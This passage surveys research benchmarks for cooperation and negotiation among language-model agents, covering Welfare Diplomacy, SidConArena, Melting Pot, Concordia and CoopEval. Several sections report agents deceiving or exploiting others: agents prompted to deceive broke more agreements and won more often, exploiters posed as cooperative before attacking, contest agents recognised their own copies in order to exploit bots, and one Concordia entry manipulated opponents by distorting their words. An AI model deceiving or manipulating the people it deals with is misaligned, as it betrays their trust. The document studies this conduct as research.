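*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková et al., 2025) tested whether the agents needed to talk to each other. GPT-4o mini played SportCo alone, with the public description of the project but no messages from the other parties. It reasoned once and proposed a deal, which passed in nine of ten runs. When all six agents negotiated, a deal passed in eight of ten.

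SportCo can use the other parties' names and the game's description to guess much of what they want. It can expect the Environmental League to oppose permanent damage to wildlife and the other cities to want compensation. The other agents don't vote. The program accepts a deal for them whenever the deal meets their thresholds, so they can influence the result only by persuading SportCo. García and colleagues conclude that the game mainly tests whether a model can infer a compromise from the description and follow the required format.

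García and colleagues also calculated which deals were on the Pareto frontier. After correcting what they considered an error in the original code, they found that 62 of the 77 passing deals in the base game were efficient. If failure didn't return the parties to their walk-away values, 705 of the 720 deals would be efficient. They infer that agents have no collective reason to improve a deal once it passes.

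A pass rate doesn't measure how much a passing deal could be improved. In the base game, the average score per party ranged from 51.5 to 69.8 points across passing deals, so a deal could pass even when another would have raised the total considerably, though perhaps at one party's expense. In another of the four games, only 34 of the 89 passing deals were efficient. In each of the other 55, at least one party could have gained without any other party losing.

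### What the 2026 reproduction found

*[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with 14 models and tested three of the original claims: that the benchmark allows objective comparisons between models, that its games are diverse and adjustable, and that greedy or hostile agents harm the group.

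They first removed two scoring errors that could inflate success. The original program lowered SportCo's threshold by 10 points, and if it couldn't read the final proposal, it scored an earlier one instead. The table shows results for the base game, with 20 negotiations per model. The last column is the difference between the first two.

| Negotiators | Deal passed | Deal satisfied all six | Deal passed but left one party below its threshold |
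|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95% | 55% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90% | 65% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 0% | 85% |
| Mistral-Small | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 10% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 5% | 50% |
| Simple rule | 63% | 47% | 16% |

Qwen2.5-72B has the third-highest pass rate, but every deal it reached left one party below its threshold. Picking passing deals at random would have met every party's threshold about 22% of the time.

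In the last row, the agents don't converse. Each takes the current deal and changes issues in its own favour, one at a time in random order, until the deal reaches the agent's own threshold. This rule satisfied all six parties more often than any language model in the table except the two DeepSeek ones. On the three additional games, it satisfied all parties at least as often as every model the researchers tried. However, an agent that stops at its threshold gets its user little more than having no deal would.

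The claim about objective comparisons did not hold, because the ranking changed with the game:

| Deals that passed | GPT-4 (original study) | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base game | 81% | 55% | 80% | 85% |
| Base game, reworded | 86% | 55% | 60% | 95% |
| Game 1 | 65% | 35% | 25% | 80% |
| Game 2 | 70% | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Game 3 | 86% | 55% | 0% | 80% |

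Mistral-Small beats GPT-4o mini by 25 points in the base game but loses to it by 55 in game 3. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since 11 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%.

Pass rates also depended on the prompt. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four optional steps in an agent's instructions: scoring earlier deals, inferring the others' preferences, listing candidate deals and planning ahead. GPT-4o mini's pass rate ranged from 5% with every step except inferring preferences to 65% with none of the steps. Qwen2.5-72B's ranged from 80% to 95%.

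In the original study, GPT-4's results ranged from 15% to 81% depending on the prompt, and the researchers then used its best prompt for the other models, which could favour GPT-4. Still, GPT-4o mini would not have beaten Qwen2.5-72B in the base game whichever of the 16 prompts they chose, so the variation between games is stronger evidence against a single ranking.

The games were adjustable, as claimed, since lower thresholds or fewer players generally led to more agreements. Their diversity was less clear, because all ten new scenarios that GPT-4 generated from the original prompt were about construction projects. After Carrasco Pollo and colleagues removed words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt, GPT-4 also produced negotiations over a military budget and a conference.

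Carrasco Pollo and colleagues consider the third claim confirmed. The agents did adopt the roles, since greedy agents kept more points for themselves and named victims got fewer. But their pass rates don't show consistent harm to the group:

| Deals that passed | GPT-4 (original study) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone willing to compromise | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| One greedy party, not SportCo | 57% | 80% | 95% |
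| SportCo greedy | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Everyone greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |
| Saboteur chooses its victim | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Saboteur has a named victim | 58% | 70% | 85% |

A greedy SportCo lowered the pass rate of all three models. A saboteur lowered only GPT-4's pass rate, and GPT-4o mini did better with a saboteur than without one. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that a single greedy party may push the others to concede sooner. If García and colleagues are right that SportCo hardly uses the other agents' messages, a saboteur may have little influence.

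### Fairness measures that miss the excluded party

The 2026 study added three measures of each proposal: the sum of the parties' points (utilitarian welfare), the lowest score of any party (egalitarian welfare), and the product of all six scores (Nash welfare). The total rose over successive rounds for a model that negotiated well, but fell and varied widely for a weak one, Phi-3.5-mini. The other two measures mostly moved with the total, which Carrasco Pollo and colleagues take as a sign that no agent was dominating the others.

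The measures can't settle the question because they use raw points rather than gains over the threshold. If a party with a threshold of 55 gets 45 points, it adds 45 to the sum and multiplies the product by 45, even though the deal leaves it 10 points below its threshold. In the base game, Qwen2.5-72B's deals always left at least one party below its threshold.

García and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference between two parties' results divided by twice the mean result. It is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 when one party gets everything. The two contracts at the start of this section have coefficients of about 0.26 and 0. With GPT-4o mini, the coefficient averaged only 0.11, yet none of the ten negotiations satisfied all six parties. Reporting how many parties fall below their thresholds, and by how much, would measure this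 harm directly.

### Welfare Diplomacy: points for disarming

A deal that passes in a scoreable game is final, but players in the board game Diplomacy have to decide whether to trust each other over years of game time. Seven players, each controlling a European power, exchange private messages and then move their armies and fleets. They compete for 34 supply centres, each of which can support one unit. The first to hold 18 wins, so one player can win only if the others lose.

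Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, changed three rules:

- After each winter, a player receives welfare points equal to its supply centres minus its military units.
- The game ends after a fixed number of years.
- Each player tries to collect as many points as possible, and nobody wins the game as such.

A power with five centres and five units earns no points that year. If it disbands three units, it earns three points, but its neighbours may find it easier to attack. All the powers can gain if they all disarm, although they may still disagree about who gets which neutral centres.

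Mukobi and colleagues proved that rational players can disarm together on a simplified map with at least six players. Each player takes one neutral centre, and all disband their units in an agreed year. If anyone attacks, the others rearm and seize the attacker's centres. Disbanding earlier gives everyone more points but leaves more time for an attack, so it works only if the others can coordinate a punishment. Disbanding two years before the end fails because an attacker can profit before the others have time to respond.

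The main score is a version of the Nash product for seven players, with a walk-away value of zero:

- u = a player's welfare points ÷ the number of years played
- Nash welfare = u₁ × u₂ × … × u₇
- root Nash welfare = the seventh root of that product

If all seven players earn 3 points a year, root Nash welfare is 3. If six earn 3.4 and one earns 0.6, the total is the same but root Nash welfare falls to about 2.65. If six earn 3.5 and one earns nothing, root Nash welfare is zero.

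In the best case, the players divide the neutral centres peacefully and disband all their units at the end of the first year. Six players then hold five centres each and one holds four, which gives a root Nash welfare of about 4.84.

Each model played all seven powers for ten game years, with three rounds of messages before each move. GPT-4 scored highest. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 both did better than players that moved at random, but several other models did not. Agents generally achieved higher welfare when they could exchange more messages.

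### Why welfare needs a measure of exploitability

The GPT-4 agents reached high welfare by disarming, but they hardly ever prepared for someone to break the peace. Mukobi and colleagues tested this by replacing one or two players with exploiters, which worked in three stages:

1. The exploiter plays like a cooperative GPT-4 agent until three years have passed or the others have ten or fewer units between them.
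2. It switches to a program that other researchers trained on standard Diplomacy, and seizes centres.
3. Once an exploiter holds more than ten centres, or two years remain, it goes back to the GPT-4 agent, disarms and collects points.

A single exploiter profited at the others' expense. The model players disbanded units while a neighbour was attacking, failed to organise a joint defence, and kept attributing peaceful motives to the attacker.

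A made-up example shows why this matters for measuring efficiency. Suppose seven players disarm in the first year and divide 34 centres as above. Over ten years they earn 340 points, 50 of which go to a player with five centres. After three years, that player rearms and takes eight centres from the others in a three-year war, during which it earns nothing. It then disbands its army and earns 13 points a year until the end:

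| | Attacker's points | Other six players' points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace for ten years | 50 | 290 | 340 |
| War from year four to year six | 67 | 241 | 308 |

The attacker gains 17 points and the others lose 49. A benchmark that tests the peaceful agents only with copies of themselves would measure the 340 points but not this loss. The agents get the 340 points only if nobody sends an attacker, and a user who noticed the weakness would have reason to send one.

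Exploitability measures that temptation. For each coalition tested, Mukobi and colleagues calculate:

member's gain = points per year as an exploiter − points per year if everyone cooperates

For each coalition, they find the smallest gain of any member, then report the largest of these values across the coalitions. In the example, there is one exploiter, which gains 1.7 points a year. If no coalition of one could gain anything, the agents' strategies would be a Nash equilibrium.

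A low exploitability score isn't enough by itself either, because an agent that keeps as many units as it has centres may be hard to exploit but earns no welfare points. Together, the two scores distinguish agents that cooperate and can defend the arrangement from agents that cooperate but are easy to exploit, and from agents that never cooperate.

A low exploitability score may mean only that the exploiter was weak, and a better one might have found an opening. Luck could also raise the score, since the researchers played one game per coalition and reported the best result. The score measures attackers' gains rather than victims' losses, so it fell when two exploiters conquered more of the map but had to share it. Reporting the other players' losses as well would avoid this problem.

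The experiments used models from 2023 and only five cooperative games per model, so they provide little evidence about current agents. The method would still work with newer models if researchers also strengthened the exploiter.

### SidConArena: trade, production and auctions

*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, June 2026) tests agents in an economy where trades are binding but players have to discover what is worth trading. It adapts the board game Sidereal Confluence. Each turn has three phases, in which players negotiate trades in ordinary language, run converters that turn some resources into others, and bid for colonies and technologies that help them produce more in later turns. A player's final score is the value of everything they hold.

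A program carries out a trade only after checking that both sides have confirmed it and own the goods, so nobody can promise something and then fail to deliver. This removes the problem of trust that Welfare Diplomacy tests, but also leaves out conditional promises and delayed payment.

Joint surplus comes from production. Suppose one player has a converter that turns three units of Energy into one Hypertech, but holds only two Energy and one Food. Another has a converter that turns two Food into goods worth 4, but holds one Food and one Energy. If Energy and Food are worth 1 each and Hypertech is worth 5, swapping one Energy for one Food doesn't immediately change either player's wealth, but it lets both converters run. The first player's holdings then rise from 3 to 5 and the second's from 2 to 4, for a joint surplus of 4.

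The auctions can use up some of that surplus. Players submit sealed bids in a currency called Ships, and the highest bidder chooses first. Each successful bidder pays its full bid, even if the item's minimum price is lower. If two players bid 6 and 5 for items with a minimum price of 2, they spend seven more Ships than they needed to, but neither could safely bid less without knowing what the other would do.

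When one model played every seat, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored highest. GPT-4o mini did much worse, and GLM-4.7 also did poorly despite being newer than GPT-5. Feng and colleagues publish these scores as a chart and don't calculate the best possible total, so the results show which models created more value but not what share of the available surplus they reached.

The researchers also ran 20 games in which different models competed and gave each model an Elo rating. Models that were strong in self-play generally remained strong, though their order changed. Like PieArena's ranking, these ratings don't reflect how much value the players created together. Twenty games are also few for ranking this many models, especially when the players start with different resources.

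Feng and colleagues examined the recorded games for agents' mistakes, one of which was overvaluing Ships in trades. The game lists a Ship's value as about 1, but GPT-4o mini traded three units of Industry, worth 1 each, for a single Ship and considered it a very good deal. The researchers think the agents confused the Ships' importance in auctions with their value in trade.

This may be poor bargaining, but it doesn't prove a joint loss, because paying too much moves value to the seller, as a higher rent does in the apartment example. A Ship that wins a profitable colony may also be worth more than its listed value. The examples are only a selection, so they don't show how often agents misprice Ships or how much value they lose by doing so.

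The agents were also passive. In one game, an agent had a scarce Hypertech that several players wanted, and it accepted the first reasonable offer without asking the others what they would offer. The seller probably got a worse deal as a result, but the group as a whole was worse off only if another buyer could have made better use of the Hypertech.

Poor planning is clearer evidence of waste. Some agents made sensible decisions each turn but never acquired the assets that would have increased production later. When every player does this, the economy produces less, and later trades can't make up the loss.

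### When only one player can win

Negotiation can also matter in a game with no joint surplus. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts four players on a map similar to the one in the board game Risk. Each has a secret goal of conquering two regions, and the first to succeed wins. Players can privately agree to send troops or not to attack each other, but these agreements are not binding. Because exactly one player wins, a deal can improve one player's chances only by reducing someone else's.

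The game therefore tests whether agents can choose useful allies and judge whom to believe. Being able to negotiate raised the agents' win rate from 12.3% to 22.2%. Telling them to deceive others when necessary raised it to 32.7%, while the share of agreements they kept fell from 70.6% to 62.2%. A benchmark for efficient agreement would usually count broken promises as failures, but in this game they can be part of a winning strategy.

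In *Cooperate to Compete*, people won 41.5% of their games against three AI opponents, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which won 44.6% from the same starting positions. People kept 65.4% of their agreements, compared with 77.7% for Gemini and 70.2% for the average AI agent. The paper's April 2026 abstract described people as significantly less reliable than AI agents, although the difference from the average agent was not statistically significant. The abstract on the paper's ICML page makes this claim only about the best human players compared with the best model.

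## Unfamiliar partners: the Melting Pot and Concordia contests

The GPT-4 agents in Welfare Diplomacy disarmed when the same model played every power, but they couldn't defend the peace once a different kind of player joined. An agent may cooperate with copies of itself only because the copies share its habits. In the negotiation between A and B, for example, an agent could learn to signal its priorities by naming its more valuable issue first. A copy would understand this and agree to the full trade, but a different agent might miss the signal and settle for an even split.

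Two contests tested whether agents also cooperate with partners they have never met. Entrants in the 2023 Melting Pot contest built agents that play simple video games, while entrants in the 2024 Concordia contest built language-model agents that take part in text-based stories.

### The game and the players in it

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the games behind the first contest. Researchers had long entered strategies in tournaments against each other, as Axelrod did, and an entrant then has to cope with whatever the others submit. Melting Pot covers a wider range of games, and its designers supply the unfamiliar players. Each test scenario has three parts:

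- The substrate is the game itself, including its map, objects and rules.
- The background population consists of bots that the designers have trained.
- The mix is how many players are bots and how many are the entrant's own agents, called focal agents.

Entrants can train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but the agents don't encounter the test bots until the evaluation. In resident mode, focal agents are the majority, which tests whether they keep cooperating when unfamiliar bots are present. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to adapt to the bots' conventions.

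In a game called Clean Up, for example, seven players earn points by eating apples, but apples grow only if someone cleans the river. One scenario places focal agents among bots that take turns cleaning. In another, bots that never clean join a group of focal agents.

An entry's score depends only on its focal agents' points:

- focal return = focal agents' total points ÷ number of focal agents
- normalised score = (focal return − worst baseline) ÷ (best baseline − worst baseline)

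The baselines are earlier agents that the designers had already tested, so a score above 1 beats the best of them.

Suppose five focal agents and two bots share the cleaning and each player earns 100 points. If the focal agents instead leave all the cleaning to the bots, each focal agent might earn 120 points and each bot 20. The group's total would fall from 700 to 640, but with baselines of 20 and 100, the entry's score would rise from 1 to 1.25.

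### The 2023 contest

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funded the contest, counts 672 submissions from 117 teams, which competed for $10,000 in prizes. The organisers, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe the four games they used:

| Game | Players | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | Cleaning the river takes time away from eating apples |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Players prefer different berries, but the most common type ripens faster |
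| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix | 8 | Players collect items that commit them to cooperate or defect with whoever they meet |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Players can keep to their own walls or seize their neighbours' |

Teams practised on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers held back another 51 for the final. Of the 23 teams in the final, eight beat the best baseline. During a ten-day practice phase, teams had received scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and could adjust their agents, so the final was not a completely fresh test.

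The winning team wrote fixed rules for each game and did no training. Agents couldn't send messages, but the winner's agents recognised each other by their movements, according to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*. In Clean Up, they lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others went to eat apples. In Territory: Rooms, each agent began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots from a beam that claims walls. If a neighbour didn't do the same, the agent treated it as a bot and tried to attack it when it came within reach.

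Other leading teams used similar signals. One also lined up its agents in Clean Up. Another meant to have its agents turn blue, an unpopular color, in Allelopathic Harvest, but it mixed up the codes for red and blue and did badly in that game.

These signals helped agents cooperate with their copies and exploit everyone else. Trivedi and colleagues found that entries with high returns for the focal agents often left the bots with low returns, especially when the focal agents followed hand-written rules. In one recorded game, two focal agents killed the only bot and then shared the territory. In a Clean Up scenario, the bots started cleaning once a focal agent did, so the focal agents prompted them to clean and then only ate apples.

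The two highest-ranked teams also did very well in a few games and very badly in others. The ranking stayed the same when the organisers dropped the best and worst quarter of runs, but this removes unusual runs rather than unusual games. The organisers concluded that ranking the teams separately in each game would have prevented a win based on a few games, and recommended more varied scenarios and more than one measure of welfare, including the effect on the bots.

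### High scores where cooperation wasn't needed

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results to separate social skills from general competence. The organisers had labelled each held-out scenario for 16 possible demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues dropped duplicate demands and any that weren't associated with lower scores, leaving seven.

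For each entry, they then estimated an ability to meet each demand and a base chance, which represents how well the entry does when a demand is absent. The expected score is the product of seven factors, one per demand. The factor is the entry's ability if the scenario makes that demand and its base chance if not. Here are two made-up entries:

| | Base chance | Reciprocity | Expected score, no demands | Expected score, reciprocity needed |
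|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70 | 0.95⁶ × 0.6 ≈ 0.44 |
| Second entry | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.98⁷ ≈ 0.87 | 0.98⁶ × 0.5 ≈ 0.44 |

The second entry is worse at reciprocity, yet it does as well as the first where reciprocity matters and better where nothing social does.

The real entries showed a similar pattern. Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues consider it plausible that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation.

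The estimates of individual abilities are less certain than the estimated difference in base chances. Some demands appeared in only a few scenarios, and partner choice, ostracism and time pressure always appeared together, so the model can't separate their effects. For several entries, the labels predicted scores so poorly that the researchers left those entries out of the comparison.

### Concordia: stories with a game master

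In Concordia, an agent writes what it wants to do in ordinary language. A language model acts as game master, like the person who runs a tabletop role-playing game. It decides what happens and tells each player what they observe. Smith and colleagues, whose analysis appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, describe five kinds of scenario:

| Scenario | What the players do |
|---|---|
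| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants negotiate prices over several rounds |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose between striking and earning a day's wage; if enough strike, everyone's pay rises |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs try to meet, and a pub may close unexpectedly |
| State Formation | Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and must satisfy their own villagers |
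| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma |

Entrants wrote only the harness, and every agent ran on the same small model, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from 2024, with a limit on how often it could call the model. The contest therefore compared designs rather than models, as Vaccaro and colleagues' competition did. Each agent also had to play characters whose memories and personalities its designer didn't know in advance.

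The contest drew 197 people, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The evaluation had two stages:

1. Each agent played in 14 held-out scenarios, in resident and visitor modes, with background players that the organisers had designed. Some of these players were naively generous, some were stubborn, and some cooperated only if others did.
2. The five agents with the highest Elo ratings played with each other and with the organisers' baseline, called the rational agent.

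The second stage is the stricter test of unfamiliar partners, because no single team designed all the players.

The organisers rescaled each scenario's payoffs so that 0 is the theoretical minimum and 1 the theoretical maximum. The average score of 0.426 isn't a share of joint surplus, because 0 is the worst possible result rather than the result of walking away. If a merchant could lose up to five coins or gain up to five, making no deal would score 0.5.

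### Few entries beat the baseline

The rational agent ranked 16th of 26 by Elo rating. When Smith and colleagues accounted for differences between scenarios, only five entries were clearly better than the baseline, and most were similar or clearly worse. The top entry, MegaMind, was rated 1588, compared with 1477 for the baseline. Under the standard Elo formula, MegaMind would beat the baseline in about 65% of comparisons.

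The order changed when the leading entries played each other:

| Agent | Elo with the organisers' players (rank) | Elo in the final (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| Loss Aversion | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Super Agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |
| MegaMind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |

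MegaMind fell from first place to last in the final, below the baseline. Under three other ranking methods, it placed fourth and the baseline placed last.

MegaMind had several "expert" personalities and picked the one best suited to counter its opponents. The winner, cgcal, looked for common ground with the other agents while keeping track of its own expected profit. The two agents differed in many other ways, and the contest didn't test either approach separately, so cgcal's win doesn't show that looking for mutual gains works better with strangers than countering them does.

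Several entrants reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. The agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios, so a low final score doesn't necessarily show the limit of what Gemma 2 could do.

### Which scenarios remained hard

The agents came close to 90% of the maximum in one scenario but did relatively poorly in most. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. Five labels each lowered an average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions, and discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. The weakest entries were notably bad at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

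With only five kinds of scenario, it is hard to tell which skill caused the difficulty. The persuasion label applies to every kind except Haggling, and the coordination label applies only to Pub Coordination. Agents may have done badly in the pub stories because coordination is hard or because of something else in those stories.

The entrants' accounts suggest that the model caused many of the failures. Entrants often found that an agent said one thing and then did another. Smith and colleagues also observed agents losing track of their task. A stronger model might make fewer of these mistakes, so the scores are weak evidence about agents built in 2026.

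### Scores that depend on a model's judgement

In SidConArena, a program checks that both players have confirmed a trade before carrying it out. In Concordia, the game master is a language model that decides from free text whether a worker has joined the strike or a merchant has accepted a price, and another language model then scores the outcome. An agent can lose points because a model misread its text, and it might gain points by describing its actions convincingly.

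Smith and colleagues don't report how often the game master or the scoring model made mistakes. Without that, it's unclear whether small differences between agents reflect their skill. The organisers could estimate the error rate by having people score a sample of the games, as Zhu and colleagues did when they used human annotators to check PieArena's lie counts.

Smith and colleagues had a language model describe each agent's behaviour, separately from the scoring, and one example in their paper shows how a model can misjudge a negotiation. In a haggling game, a merchant called Maeve said she had paid two coins for each apple, then offered to sell them for one and a half each, and later for one and a quarter. The model praised her adaptability and called the result a pragmatic agreement. If Maeve's stated cost was true, her last offer would have lost her three-quarters of a coin on every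 apple.

### One agent's payoff as a measure of joint welfare

Concordia, like Melting Pot, ranks entrants only by their own payoffs. This can be a fair measure of cooperation because the organisers chose situations that reward mutual gains, but it works better for some scenarios than for others. Workers who organise a successful strike raise everyone's wages, but a merchant who gets a better price only takes coins from the other merchant, unless the trade would otherwise have failed.

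Some held-out scenarios also included uncooperative partners, to test whether agents could protect themselves. An agent may score well in these scenarios by refusing to cooperate. One entry, according to its designers, manipulated its opponents' reasoning by repeating altered versions of what they had said. Because the rankings leave out the other players' payoffs, a reader can't tell whether an agent's gains came at its partners' expense. Prizes for rank are another reason to harm rivals, particularly in a final with only six agents.

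Two entries, Secret AIgent and Sherlock, tried to recognise their own copies, as the Melting Pot winners had done, but came only 20th and 23rd. The organisers could check directly for exploitation by reporting the other players' average payoff next to the entrant's, as Trivedi and colleagues suggested after the first contest.

### A winner that depends on the ranking method

In its announcement, the Cooperative AI Foundation planned to rank agents by their average returns. Smith and colleagues used Elo ratings instead, because the scenarios' random settings made raw payoffs hard to compare. They then ranked the same results in four other ways:

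- Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats head to head, whether narrowly or easily.
- Ranked Pairs starts with the clearest head-to-head wins and ignores any later one that would contradict them.
- Iterative Maximal Lotteries finds the agent, or mix of agents, that no other beats on average, then removes it and repeats the process for the next places.
- Evaluation without Aggregation treats every run as a separate election instead of first averaging the runs of each scenario.

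Copeland scores and Elo ratings can rank the same agents differently, even when both are calculated correctly. An agent that beats every rival in eight of 14 scenarios gets a perfect Copeland score, but an agent that narrowly loses to one rival and beats all the others in 13 of 14 scenarios can have a higher Elo rating.

The table shows the first-stage places of eight agents, with an equals sign for ties:

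| Agent | Elo | Maximal Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Without Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Super Agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= |
| cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 |
| Loss Aversion | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= |
| v2v | 7 | 3 | 2= | 6= | 9 |
| Synthetic ToM | 10 | 9 | 9 | 6= | 2= |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 16= |

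The choice of method could have changed who won. Five entries advanced to the final, which cgcal won under all four methods used there. But cgcal would not have reached the final if the first stage had been decided by Ranked Pairs or Evaluation without Aggregation. In the first stage, only MegaMind was in the top three under every method, so Smith and colleagues' statement that the top three agents were consistently the strongest across all the methods is true only of the final.

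The baseline's place hardly changes, so the finding that many entries did no better than a simple agent doesn't depend on the ranking method.

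## Social dilemmas with contracts and mediators: CoopEval

The workers in Concordia's strike story all know that a successful strike would be best for them, but each would rather earn a day's wage while the others strike. This is a social dilemma, a game in which self-interest leads each party to defect even though they would all do better if everyone cooperated. Agents in a social dilemma can identify the efficient outcome from the payoffs, whereas agents negotiating a job offer first have to discover it. The hard part is protecting agents who cooperate from others who defect.

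*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) compares four mechanisms that can make cooperation safe. It tests whether language models that pursue only their own points can use these mechanisms to cooperate.

### How a side payment makes cooperation safe

CoopEval's version of the prisoner's dilemma has these payoffs:

| Your points / the other player's | Other cooperates | Other defects |
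|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 / 2 | 0 / 3 |
| You defect | 3 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1 each. They would get 2 each if both cooperated.

Now suppose both first sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other player 2 points:

| Your points / the other player's | Other cooperates | Other defects |
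|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| You defect | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

Cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 point makes cooperating the better choice. If both cooperate, neither pays. The payment has to be binding, as trades are in SidConArena, because a player who had already defected would have no reason to keep a promise to pay.

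### Four dilemmas, four mechanisms and six agents

| Game | What the players choose | Points each if all defect | Points each if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate or defect | 1 | 2 |
| Public Goods (three players) | Keep a point, or add it to a pot that grows by half and pays everyone equally | 1 | 1.5 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Name a price from 2 to 5; the lower price counts, with 2 points extra for whoever named it and 2 less for the other | 2 | 5 |
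| Trust | One player decides whether to invest more, and the other whether to share the returns | 4 | 10 |

The six agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues prompted each agent to maximise its own total points. They ran every combination of agents three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

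Two of the mechanisms, repetition and reputation, rely on future rounds. Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they see the last three rounds. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever, each expects 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 points. A player who instead defects at once expects 3 points from the first round and 4 from later rounds, for a total of 7. Under reputation, players change partners every round and see the new partner's record. A longer version of the record also covers the partner's former partners and those players' partners.

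Mediation lets players hand their move to a third party. It works as follows:

1. Each agent proposes a rule that sets the mediator's action for each possible number of players who delegate to it.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and approves as many as it likes. The proposal with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random.
3. Each agent either chooses its own action or delegates.
4. The mediator counts the delegating players and plays the action in the rule for all of them.

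In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate to it and defects if only one does. Two players who delegate get 2 points each. A player who defects against a delegating partner gets only 1, because the mediator also defects. Delegating is then never worse than the alternatives. A mediator that always cooperated would fail, because the other player could defect against it and get 3.

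The contract protocol has an extra step, in which the players sign:

1. Each agent proposes a whole number for every action. A player who takes an action with a positive number receives that many points from the others, and a negative number means the player pays them.
2. The agents vote on the proposals in the same way as for mediators.
3. Each agent decides whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if everyone signs.
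4. The agents play the game, and a program adds the payments to their scores.

In this format, the contract in the example is 0 for cooperating and −2 for defecting.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that self-interested players can sustain full cooperation in these games under repetition, the longer reputation record, mediation and contracts. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, so the proof doesn't show which one real agents will manage to use.

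### Contracts did best, mainly because of one game

Tewolde and colleagues put all four games on one scale:

normalised score = (average payoff − payoff if all defect) ÷ (payoff if all cooperate − payoff if all defect)

Averaged over all players, this score is the share of the joint surplus they reached, where the walk-away value is the payoff when everyone defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods, it also equals the proportion of cooperative choices. The table's scores for single games are the paper's average payoffs rescaled in this way.

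| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | All four games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
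| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, except in Public Goods, where it kept its point about 80% of the time.

Contracts outperform mediation mostly because of the Public Goods game. Over the other three games, contracts average 0.78 and mediation 0.77. Mediation may do worse with three players because a single player who refuses to delegate can make the mediator defect for the other two. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. A well-designed contract gives each player a reason to cooperate whatever the others do.

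The ranking also depends on the type of problem. Tewolde and colleagues added Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is already the best reply to a partner who cooperates, so the players only have to trust each other. Contracts scored lowest of the five mechanisms in this game, at 4.33 points out of 5, and the simpler reputation record scored highest, at 4.96.

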